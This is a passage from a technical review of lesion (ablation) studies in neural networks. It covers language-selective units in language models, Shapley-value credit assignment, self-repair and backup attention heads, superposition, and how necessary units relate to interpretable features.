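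Lesioning 22 units shared by angry and happy speech, by setting them to zero, lowered accuracy on those two emotions but changed accuracy on the others little. Lesioning a random group of the same size had smaller, scattered effects. This is evidence that the 22 units help recognise anger and happiness, but it is only half of a double dissociation, because there was no corresponding lesion for other emotions, such as sadness and fear.

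The music result fits less well. The intact model recognised classical music and jazz perfectly, and Kawamura and colleagues zeroed 26 units that the two genres shared. They report that accuracy improved for country and pop, and mention no loss for classical or jazz. Random lesions had no effect. They suggest that the model had relied too heavily on these units and misclassified other genres as a result. If so, the units influenced the model's answers but weren't needed to recognise the genres that activated them. Classical and jazz may also have been so easy to recognise that other units were enough.

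### Language-selective units in language models

In people, damage confined to the brain's language areas can severely impair language but leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have a group of units similar to these areas. They used a localizer, a test neuroscientists use to find the language areas, and gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words. For every unit, they calculated a t statistic comparing its responses to the sentences with its responses to the strings, then selected the units with the highest values.

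A unit here is one dimension of the residual stream at the output of one block of layers. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 blocks and 4,096 dimensions, so it has 131,072 units. The top 1% is about 1,311 units and the top 0.125% is about 164. AlKhamissi and colleagues located such units in 18 models and tested language lesions in ten of them.

After lesions to the top 1% of units, models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox". Mistral-7B, for example, mostly repeated the word "fool". Lesioning the same number of random units left the usual ending intact. Even the 0.125% lesion lowered performance on three sets of language tests by an average of about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. The models became much worse at judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a review is positive, while their performance on two tasks that involve drawing inferences from text changed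 less.

Each random result was an average over three groups, which is enough to show that an effect this large is unusual. But the groups matched the language units only in number. If the localizer selects dimensions with the very large activations that Sun and colleagues studied, zeroing them could disable the model for reasons unrelated to language. Choosing random units with activity similar to that of the language units, or replacing each unit's activation with its mean instead of zero, would test this.

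The result also doesn't show a double dissociation between language and reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand the question, so it fails any task given in words. Human patients differ because they can still do arithmetic with written digits or solve a visual puzzle. The lesioned models may have lost language in particular, or the ability to process text of any kind.

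### Failed and weak replications beyond language

The same method worked much less consistently for reasoning and for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. For reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared 100 hard arithmetic problems with 100 easy ones. For theory of mind, they compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or signs. They then lesioned the top 1% of units in ten models.

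Lesioning reasoning units should do more harm as problems get harder. Only three of the ten models showed this pattern on a mathematics test, and only four showed evidence of units specialised for theory of mind. AlKhamissi and colleagues report statistically significant effects within these subsets, but this is weak support for specialisation. The subsets contain only models that showed the expected pattern, and a few of the ten could have shown it by chance.

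In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed this up with 11 language models and five models that also process images. The models had between 3 billion and 90 billion parameters, so the small size of the earlier models is unlikely to explain the inconsistent results. They used the same two localizers, set the top 1% of units to zero, and compared the damage with that from zeroing 15 random groups of units and the least active 1%. They measured the damage on three tests of theory of mind and three of mathematical or visual reasoning.

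Lesioning the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than the control lesions on any of the six tests. On the mathematics test MATH, lesioning the least active units lowered accuracy significantly more than lesioning the top units. The localizers did even worse in the comparison across tasks, where lesioning the arithmetic units lowered accuracy on all three theory-of-mind tests more than lesioning the theory-of-mind units did.

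Jamaa and colleagues also scored the choice the model wrote, whereas the earlier study compared the probabilities of the options. This could explain some of the differences in results, though a specialised group of units should matter under either method. Lesioning the "least active" units may have caused damage because residual-stream activations can be negative. Unless the researchers ranked units by absolute size, the lowest values may be far from zero, and setting them to zero could be a large change.

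The inputs may be a bigger problem. The hard arithmetic problems used numbers between 100 and 200, while the easy ones used numbers up to 20. A localizer could therefore select units that respond to three-digit numbers and miss units needed for all arithmetic, because those respond similarly to both sets. For theory of mind, ten stories per set are very few for testing more than 100,000 units. If no unit in LLaMA-3-8B distinguished the two sets, the top 1% would still have t values above about 2.5 by chance. Jamaa and colleagues recommend more varied inputs and suggest looking at units inside the blocks as well as the blocks' outputs.

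These failures show that a contrast that works for people may not identify a specialised group in a language model, even if one exists. They don't overturn the result for language units, which the follow-up did not test.

### When 28 units matter, and for what

A very small group can do a lot of damage if the contrast is right. In the experiment from *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* described earlier, switching off 28 units lowered the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by 17.8 points, from 60.6% to 42.8%. The researchers chose them by the difference in impact between 10,000 HellaSwag questions and 10,000 random inputs. The comparison groups, chosen by average impact or at random, cost only 0.3 and 0.1 points. (The results table gives the group size as 25, but the stated share of 0.006% fits 28 better.)

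Impact here is the absolute value of a unit's output before later weights act on it, so the method is close to an ordinary localizer that disregards sign. Because the score excludes those weights, a unit can have a high average impact but little influence on the answer.

The 28 units were important, but not specifically for HellaSwag. The table compares the loss with how far above chance the intact model scored, since a model that guesses still gets some multiple-choice questions right:

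| Test | Intact accuracy | Lesioned accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 66.9% | 52.9% | 33% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 55.7% | 40.9% | 48% |
| XWinograd (pronouns) | 86.5% | 68.6% | 49% |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 72.4% | 60.5% | 53% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 45.9% | 32.0% | 67% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 36.3% | 2.0% | 94% |

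By this measure, performance fell least on the test that the researchers used to choose the units. Because they contrasted that test with random text, they may have selected units that help with any question or any well-formed passage. Comparing HellaSwag with TriviaQA would be a better way to look for units specialised for everyday reasoning.

In the same experiment, the effect of a lesion depended heavily on group size. Lesioning 560 units, 20 per layer, chosen by how often they had a high impact on random inputs, lowered the average score by 23.5 points. So units with high general impact can matter, even though 28 units chosen by average impact did not. The 560 may include many of the 28 contrast units, because the paper presents the smaller lesions as a way to find which units in the larger group matter most.

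A researcher should therefore repeat a group lesion at several thresholds. If the effect appears only when the top 1% of units are lesioned, and not the top 0.5% or 2%, the choice of threshold may have produced it. It also helps to lesion the next most selective 1% by themselves. If this impairs the network just as severely, the original threshold separated units that play similar roles.

### A double dissociation in larger language models

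The best evidence so far for specialised groups of units in language models comes from a method that chooses them by their estimated effects. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

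For each task, they made pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each feed-forward unit, they took the difference in activation between the two problems and multiplied it by how fast the model's preference between the answers changes with that activation, as in the slope-based estimate described earlier. An ordinary localizer uses only the difference in activation, so it can select units that don't affect the answer.

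Han and colleagues lesioned the top 0.1% of units for one task by replacing their activations with those from the other problem in the pair. They then measured accuracy on each of the other 45 tasks, which kept the test separate from the task used to choose the units.

| Domain of the lesioned units | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Fall in accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|
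| Language | 20.4% | below 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Lesioning a domain's units reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% on that domain's tasks and 2.5% on other domains' tasks. Accuracy on each domain's tasks also fell much more after lesions to that domain's units than after lesions to other domains' units, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the pattern. The researchers found the same pattern whether they set units to zero or to their means, so the double dissociation probably doesn't come from the kind of imbalance in the invented two-unit network. It also held for other thresholds.

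The averages may overstate how broad the specialisation is. Nine of the 20 formal-reasoning tasks are arithmetic problems, and some repeat the same operations in digits and in words, so we would expect them to share units. Tasks within a domain also share vocabulary. Han and colleagues checked for this by testing GPT-2, which can represent many of the same words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its units separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This is only a partial check, because estimated effects may be mostly noise in a model that can't do the task. Han and colleagues also found that overlap between tasks' units remained informative after controlling for prompt similarity.

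The results for language seem to conflict with those of AlKhamissi and colleagues, who found that a model without its language units couldn't do any verbal task. Much of the difference is probably due to the contrasts the studies used to select units. Comparing sentences to made-up words can select all the units a model needs to process ordinary text. Comparing "the key is" to "the keys are" excludes most of those and leaves the units that handle one point of grammar. After lesions to the grammar units, the larger models made grammatical errors but could still mostly reason. The studies also lesioned different kinds of unit and different proportions of them, so a direct test would apply both contrasts to the same set of units in one model and lesion groups of equal size.

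## Lesions when units are redundant or interact

If two units do the same job, a researcher who lesions them one at a time may conclude that the network needs neither. Suppose a network scores 100 points on a test. Units A and B are duplicates, and either alone can supply 80 of those points. Unit C supplies the remaining 20.

| Units lesioned | Score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 0 |
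| C | 80 | 20 |
| A and B | 20 | 80 |

Lesioning one unit at a time makes C look like the most important unit and leaves 80 points unexplained. The network can do without either A or B, but not without both.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found signs of this in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They lesioned the 20 units in its first hidden layer singly and in pairs. Lesioning some pairs did more damage than the two single lesions added together. In one case, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s only when both units were gone. Improvements could also exceed the sum of the separate effects. Lesioning units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, while lesioning them separately raised it by 3.14 and 0.45 points.

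Lesioning two units together can reduce accuracy by more than the two separate lesions combined, even when the units carry different information. Suppose a network scores "dog" 5 points above "cat" on a photograph, and two units add 3 points each to that lead, one because of the ears and the other because of the fur. Lesioning either unit leaves "dog" ahead by 2, so the answer stays the same, but lesioning both puts "dog" behind by 1. Measuring the lead instead of accuracy avoids this problem, because the lead falls by 3 for each unit and by 6 for the pair.

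### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit among members of a group in the 1950s. Applied to a network, his method starts with every unit lesioned, restores the units one at a time, and credits each unit with the resulting change in score. Because the credit depends on the order, the method averages over all possible orders:

| Order of restoring units | A adds | B adds | C adds |
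|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 | 40 | 20 |

In symbols, the Shapley value of unit i in a network of n units is

γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the units, S is the set of units that come before unit i in an order, and v(S) is the network's performance when only the units in S are intact. Interchangeable units get equal values, and a unit that never changes performance gets zero. The values add up to the intact network's performance minus its performance with every unit lesioned. For a ten-class classifier, accuracy with every unit lesioned is usually about 10%.

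Going through every order is impossible for all but tiny networks, so researchers take a sample:

1. Put the units in a random order and lesion all of them.
2. Restore them one by one in that order, measuring performance each time.
3. Credit each unit with the change that followed its return.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average the credits.

In the example, unit A gets 0 or 80 points with equal probability, so its average over 1,000 random orders has a standard error of about 1.3 points. For a layer of 64 units, 1,000 orders take about 64,000 test runs. The 2025 paper *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* describes this kind of analysis for the units of any trained network.

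A Shapley value gives a unit's average contribution but not how the unit works with others. Here are three ways in which A and B could supply the same 80 points:

| Arrangement | Loss from lesioning A | Loss from lesioning A and B | Shapley value of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit supplies all 80 | 0 | 80 | 40 | −80 |
| Each supplies its own 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| They supply 80 only together | 80 | 80 | 40 | 80 |

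The Shapley value is 40 in every row, even though lesioning A costs nothing in the first network and 80 points in the last. The final column uses a measure that Fakhar and Hilgetag applied to pairs:

interaction = value of the pair treated as one unit − value of A with B lesioned − value of B with A lesioned

A negative result means the units overlap, and a positive one means they contribute more together than separately. A researcher who wants to know whether a unit is necessary should therefore report its single-lesion effect alongside its Shapley value.

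### A small network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag tested both methods on a network small enough to study completely. They used an evolutionary algorithm that changes a network's connections as well as its weights, and kept the best of 32 candidates. This network has 19 units and 51 connections. Twelve units receive a compressed description of two frames of the game, and six represent the possible actions. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

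They first lesioned every unit and every connection, one at a time, and let each damaged network play 8,192 games. Among the units, lesioning input unit −1 or −9 did the most harm, while lesioning unit 0 did very little. Yet the most damaging connection to lesion was the one from unit 0 back to itself. Cutting this connection did far more harm than lesioning the whole unit, which removed that connection and ten others.

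The explanation is that unit 0 stands for "no action". Input unit −4 drives it, while its connection to itself inhibits it and keeps it from winning against the other actions. An invented example with simple numbers shows how this works. Suppose the best other action has a score of 3. Unit 0 gets 6 from its input and −5 from its self-connection, which the example treats as fixed:

| Lesion | Score for "no action" | Result |
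|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | The network plays |
| Self-connection | 6 | The network does nothing |
| Input from unit −4 | −5 | The network plays |
| Both connections | 0 | The network plays |
| All of unit 0 | 0 | The network plays |

Cutting the self-connection leaves the input unopposed, so the network stands still and gets shot. Cutting the input as well removes the problem. Neuroscientists call this pattern the Sprague effect, after experiments on cats in which a second brain lesion partly restored vision-guided behaviour that the first had impaired. A researcher who treats the first deficit as proof that the behaviour depends on the damaged part can be misled, because in this network the self-connection is necessary only while the input is working.

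Shapley values reflect the conflict between the two connections. In the invented example, restoring the input connection first stops the network from playing, while restoring it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is minus half of the network's performance. The self-connection gets plus half, because restoring it second lets the network play again and restoring it first changes nothing. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same signs in the real network, using 1,000 random orders to estimate each connection's Shapley value. The input connection had a large negative value even though cutting it alone was harmless. In a separate analysis of pairs, these two connections had the strongest positive interaction of any pair.

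Unit 0 had the highest Shapley value. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute this to its self-connection, but that can't be the whole explanation. Lesioning unit 0 removes both the self-connection and the input it holds back, so the unit as a whole doesn't protect the network from that input. Lesioning unit 0 alone had little effect, so its high Shapley value must come mostly from its contributions to networks that had already lost other units.

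A single lesion accurately measures what the intact network loses when a unit is removed, while a Shapley value also includes what the unit does in damaged networks. It is therefore hard to agree with Fakhar and Hilgetag that single lesions give "biased" results. They found that single lesions with a larger effect on the score caused larger changes in the correlations between units' activity, while Shapley values were unrelated to those changes. They think the agreement between the two effects of single lesions gives false confidence in the method. It is equally consistent with the change in score and the change in correlations both describing the intact network correctly.

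The Sprague effect is well supported in this network, because Fakhar and Hilgetag identified the connections responsible and explained how those connections produce it. They found several other pairs that showed the effect, but they estimated the interactions from only 100 orders and chose the threshold arbitrarily, as they acknowledge. It is unknown how often the effect occurs in large networks.

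### A barely active unit with a large contribution

A unit's activity can also be a poor guide to its Shapley value. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) studied a network with 36 hidden units that feed back into one another. The network learned to continue a chaotic series of numbers, and training changed only the weights from the hidden units to the output. The researchers calculated a Shapley value for each unit at each time step. The units' values at each step add up to the network's output at that step.

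Unit 32 was almost silent, with activations between −0.0003 and 0.007, but it contributed a lot to the output. Large output weights partly explain such cases. An activation of 0.005 with a weight of 100 adds 0.5 to the output, as much as an activation of 0.5 with a weight of 1. The unit with the largest output weight varied little in activity but widely in its contribution to the output, while the unit with the smallest weight showed the reverse. This pattern held in 50 repetitions with different random seeds.

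Weights don't fully explain how a unit's activity relates to its contribution, though. For some units, the two were nearly uncorrelated. If each unit only added its weighted activation to the output, they would rise and fall together or move in exactly opposite directions. Fakhar and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to interactions: lesioning one unit changes the activity of the others, so its contribution includes its indirect effects through them.

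The result may partly reflect the task. Small disturbances grow quickly in a chaotic series, so a lesion may alter outputs much later in the series regardless of what the unit normally does. However, the researchers found a similar mismatch in a second network that produces sine waves, which suggests that chaos isn't the only cause. Both networks are small and recurrent, and image classifiers may behave differently. Still, discarding the least active units before a lesion study, as Kawamura and colleagues did with their audio model, could remove a unit like this one before it is tested.

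### How later layers make up for a lesion

In language models, later components often respond to a lesion in a way that reduces the damage, which researchers call self-repair. The lesion changes the inputs to these components, so their outputs change even though the weights stay fixed.

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with its lesion effect. The direct effect is the amount the component adds to the next word's score, or logit, directly rather than through later components. If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but lesioning the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

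In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that lesion effects were smaller than direct effects for most layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters. One would expect them to be larger, because a lesion also deprives later layers of information. The researchers used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on another prompt. At middle layers, the rest of the model made up about 70% of the lost logit.

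McGrath and colleagues found two ways that a model compensated for a lesion. In one example, after they lesioned the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading word, also lowered it less. The model had trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected causes models to compensate. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so favour robust models.

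In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) lesioned individual attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and uneven. Even for the same head, the amount that later components made up for could vary from almost none of the loss to more than all of it from one word to the next.

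Some of the repair comes from normalization rather than from another component taking over. Before producing its logits, a language model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. If a lesion makes the stream 2% smaller, this step makes everything left in it about 2% larger, which raises a logit of 15 by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. Setting a head's output to zero tends to shrink the stream most, and in some cases it raised the correct word's logit. They suggest using a replacement value other than zero or freezing the normalization during the lesion.

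Individual feed-forward units also contributed to this repair. In Llama-7B, a single unit in the last layer often made up for at least 10% of one head's lost direct effect, but the unit varied with the text. In a smaller model, no unit was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16% of the words examined. Researchers therefore can't assume that a head has one fixed set of backups.

### Backups that single lesions miss

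The clearest example of self-repair comes from GPT-2 small, when it has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Three attention heads do much of the copying of the name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that lesioning all three reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads compensate for much of the loss. Lesioning all eleven heads together does 1.9 times the total damage of lesioning each one separately.

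A backup that does nothing until another component fails has no lesion effect in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that its activation, its single-lesion effect and the slope of the output with respect to its activation can all be identical to those of an irrelevant component. Their solution is to lesion every candidate twice:

growth = size of the effect with the main components lesioned − size of the effect in the intact model

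In the example of units A, B and C, suppose a researcher treats A as the main component. Lesioning B has no effect while A is intact but an 80-point effect once A is gone, so B is a backup for A. C is not a backup for A, because lesioning it has a 20-point effect in both cases.

To test the method, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small by growth. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by their single-lesion effects. When they instead lesioned other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly below chance. The method needs only two lesion measurements per candidate, but a researcher must already know the main components.

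Not every set of components has a backup of this kind. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, removed the connections that four language models used to handle the concept of animacy, then searched the rest of each model for replacements and found almost none. The search looked for small sets of connections, so it could have missed a backup spread across much of the model.

Self-repair also occurs outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, another 2026 paper, lesioned groups and pairs of blocks in an image model and compared these lesions with artificial disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the blocks computed. Compensation depended on what the blocks computed, so the size of the disturbance alone didn't explain it.

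### Backups or standing opposition

A unit that seems to act as a backup for a lesioned unit may only have stopped counteracting it. Suppose one unit adds 10 to the correct answer's score and a later unit responds by subtracting 7, for a net gain of 3. Lesioning the first unit also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3, and the later unit seems to have restored the other 7 points.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. They gave four language models pairs of true and false statements that differed in one detail. In each model, they found one or two feed-forward units that carried much of the signal for whether a statement was true. Instead of only removing this signal, they varied its strength, λ, from its normal value (1) through no signal (0) to a fully reversed signal (−1). They then measured how much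 each later unit or direction contributed to the model's verdict. Their proposed law is a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γλ

Here γ is a slope, not the Shapley value. The later unit opposes the signal if γ is negative and passes it on if γ is positive. A dormant backup would instead do nothing as the signal weakened, then switch on at some point.

Of the 81 later units and directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 opposed the signal and 16 passed it on. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted contributions at the half-strength points fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). Slopes were steeper for units whose incoming weights aligned better with the main unit's output, as expected if the opposition is built into the model.

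This is good evidence that many components respond gradually, but it doesn't rule out dormant backups. Ahmad and colleagues chose units and directions that raised or lowered the scores of words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may not apply to other units and directions. They also acknowledge that the half-strength test can't distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven opposed the signal. The other three may work in another way.

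Measuring a component only before and after a complete lesion can't show whether it is a backup or an opponent. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, also from 2026, lesioned ten heads in GPT-2 XL and found that the rest of the model compensated for 0.97 logits. Just over half of this, 0.51, came from components other than the heads known to suppress the answer. Those components could be backups or unidentified opponents. Weakening the lesioned heads in steps would help to distinguish the two.

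The experiment by Ahmad and colleagues is also evidence about whether single units can be necessary. The researchers gave the one or two main units in each model the activations they had for the opposite statement, and this reduced the model's preference for the correct verdict by 53% to 57%. Self-repair therefore didn't hide these units' importance. An ordinary lesion would probably do less damage, because it removes the units' signal, whereas the swap reverses it.

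### Recovery through retraining

Recovery after retraining differs from self-repair because retraining changes the weights. Meyes and colleagues studied it in VGG-19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They removed a random quarter of the feature maps in one of the two layers where lesions did the most harm, then retrained only the layers after it. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct class was among the network's top five predictions. After one pass through the training photographs, accuracy was within 1 percentage point of its original level.

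They then repeated the cycle of damage and retraining until about 80% of the layer's feature maps were gone, and accuracy still recovered to within 4 points of the original. The remaining fifth of the layer evidently carried enough information for the later layers to do nearly as well once they had learned to use it.

The experiment shows that the network could learn to manage without the lost feature maps, which is the same kind of conclusion that Leavitt and Morcos drew about class-selective units. It doesn't show that the feature maps were redundant in the trained network, since losing them lowered accuracy before retraining, in some cases severely. Even one pass through ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million training photographs gives the later layers a lot of opportunity to adapt.

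Recovery isn't guaranteed, either, as Chen and colleagues showed when they retrained a ResNet-18 without its largest weights. But they had damaged the whole network, whereas Meyes and colleagues removed randomly chosen feature maps from only one layer.

### The limits of lesioning many units

Testing every combination of n units takes 2ⁿ lesions, counting the intact network:

| Network or layer | Units | Combinations | Pairs |
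|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders network | 19 | 524,288 | 171 |
| Third layer of the small classifier | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2,016 |
| Feed-forward units of GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 10¹¹⁰⁹⁷ | about 679 million |

Sampling makes Shapley values practical for a layer of 64 units, but 1,000 random orders for GPT-2 small would still take about 37 million measurements. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, reduced the number of measurements by searching only for the units with the highest values and measuring clearly unimportant units less often. Removing just the 30 highest-scoring feature maps from Inception-v3, another image classifier, effectively destroyed its accuracy on ImageNet. This confirms that the maps matter as a group, but not that each of them is necessary.

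Most of the networks in a Shapley calculation are also badly damaged, a problem that a faster computer wouldn't solve. A unit is equally likely to come at any position in a random order, so only about a tenth of the measurements for each unit come from networks with at least 90% of the other units working.

As an extreme example, suppose a classifier has 100 interchangeable units, and its accuracy is 90% if at least 60 of them work and 10% otherwise. Each unit then has a Shapley value of 0.8 points, because if the units are restored in random order, it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the sixtieth, which raises accuracy by 80 points. But lesioning any one unit of the intact network, or even any 40, does not reduce accuracy. A unit's Shapley value comes entirely from the effect of removing it when 40 others are already gone.

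Heavier lesions are also more likely to produce activations that no input would cause. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of such activations. Choosing better replacement values doesn't remove the problem, because values that are each normal for their own unit can still form an abnormal combination.

One compromise is to average a unit's contribution only over networks missing a few other units, for example up to 10% of the layer. The result is no longer a Shapley value, and the contributions no longer add up to the network's total performance. But the lesioned networks are closer to the one the researcher wants to understand, and the average correctly gives zero to every unit in the extreme case above.

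A researcher can check a unit for backups by lesioning it and then retesting each of the other units, as Gong and colleagues did with attention heads. In a layer of 64 units, this takes only 63 more lesions. It works better than looking for units with similar tuning, because a backup may be inactive until the first unit is lesioned. The test can still miss larger groups. If three units are duplicates, performance drops only when all three are lesioned.

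## Whether necessary units match interpretable features

A network can depend on units that have no clear interpretation and work without some that do. Sometimes an interpretable feature corresponds to a group of units or a direction in activation space rather than a single unit.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

In the microprocessor lesion study mentioned earlier, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, which engineers already understand. The processor has 3,510 transistors, and they tested each lesion on the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

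| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| All three | 1,560 |
| One or two | 385 (the remainder) |

A "Donkey Kong transistor" is part of a general-purpose circuit, such as an adder. Lesioning it stops only Donkey Kong if the other two games don't need that circuit while starting up, and a fourth game might also need it.

Engineers have names for parts of the processor, but mostly for parts larger than a single transistor. A few transistors form a logic gate, several gates form an adder, and the adder belongs to the unit that does arithmetic. Lesioning instead groups transistors by the game they are necessary for, although no part of the processor is specific to a particular game.

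Jonas and Kording suggest that a narrower test, such as making the processor repeat one arithmetic operation, could have given more meaningful results. Han and colleagues did something similar for language models, using pairs of nearly identical problems. The processor may also exaggerate the difficulty, because one wrong bit can crash a program, while most single-unit lesions in a network change its answers only slightly.

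The grass unit described at the beginning shows the opposite mismatch because it has an obvious name but the network doesn't need it.

### Three features in two units

Superposition gives a more specific reason for the mismatch. Suppose a layer has two units but stores three features, fur, wheels and water, as directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Angle | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0° | 1 | 0 |
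| Wheels | 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Water | 240° | −0.5 | −0.87 |

(The activations can be negative, as in the residual stream of a language model.)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's activation by the feature's value for that unit, adds the two products and replaces a negative total with zero. For a photograph with only fur, the total is 1 for fur and −0.5 for each of the other two features, which the layer replaces with zero. The layer therefore reads any feature correctly when it appears alone. When fur and wheels appear together, each gets a reading of 0.5, and when all three features are present, the activations cancel out.

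This arrangement works well if the features are rare. If each appears independently in 5% of photographs, only about 5% of the photographs that contain any of them contain more than one.

Here is what remains of each feature's reading after a lesion, when that feature is the only one present:

| Lesion | Fur | Wheels | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 at zero | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
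| Unit 2 at zero | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wheels direction removed | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Zeroing unit 1 removes all of the fur signal and 25% of the wheels and water signals, measured by squared length, so calling it a fur unit would be only partly right. Zeroing unit 2 leaves fur intact but removes 75% of the wheels and water signals, including all of the difference between them. Both features then produce the same activations, −0.5 in unit 1 and 0 in unit 2, so no later layer can tell them apart. The network needs unit 2, but no single feature name fits it because its activation rises for wheels and falls for water.

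Removing the wheels direction is more precise, since it eliminates wheels completely. But it still reduces fur and water by 25% each, because the three directions are not at right angles to each other.

Real layers have many more units. In a layer of 64 units, a feature with a random direction has on average 1/64 of its squared length, or 1.6%, on any given unit. Zeroing one unit then barely affects any feature, while removing one feature's direction eliminates that feature and removes about 1.6% of the squared length of each of the others. Small single-unit lesion effects are therefore expected if features are spread over many units, even if no unit has a backup.

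### When networks use superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* tested when small networks store features this way. In one experiment, a network was trained to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. According to the paper, it is very unclear how far such results apply to real networks.

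The features in these networks were artificial. Real features often occur together, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that the arrangement of features for the months of the year matches how often they are active together. If related features therefore lie closer together, removing one feature's direction will damage the related features by more than the average amount.

A unit that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. The idea is older than the term, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1981. The paper also distinguishes polysemantic units from superposition, though the two are related. Network B, one of the two invented networks at the beginning, has a unit that responds to both dogs and airplanes even though the network has room for separate dog and cat directions.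 When a network has no more features than units, the feature directions can be at right angles, and a researcher can then remove one without affecting the others.

### Matching units with visual concepts

If superposition were the whole story, units would have no special claim to be features. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, found that in image classifiers they do have one. The researchers collected images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the positions in the images where its activation was highest and compared them with the positions of each concept:

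score = area that the unit and the concept share / area that either covers

This score, intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04.

That cutoff of 0.04 is low. In a later version of the method, each unit marks the 1% of positions where it responds most strongly. If a concept also covers 1% of positions, a score of 0.04 means that less than 8% of the unit's marked area falls on the concept. That is well above the 1% expected by chance, but most of the unit's strongest responses are to something else. But a low score can reflect a small object rather than a poor detector, because a concept that covers only 0.1% of positions can't score above 0.1 even if the unit marks all of it.

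Among units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret consistently, human raters found 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the list of concepts had too few simple colours and textures. A unit that responds clearly to something missing from the list will still get a low score.

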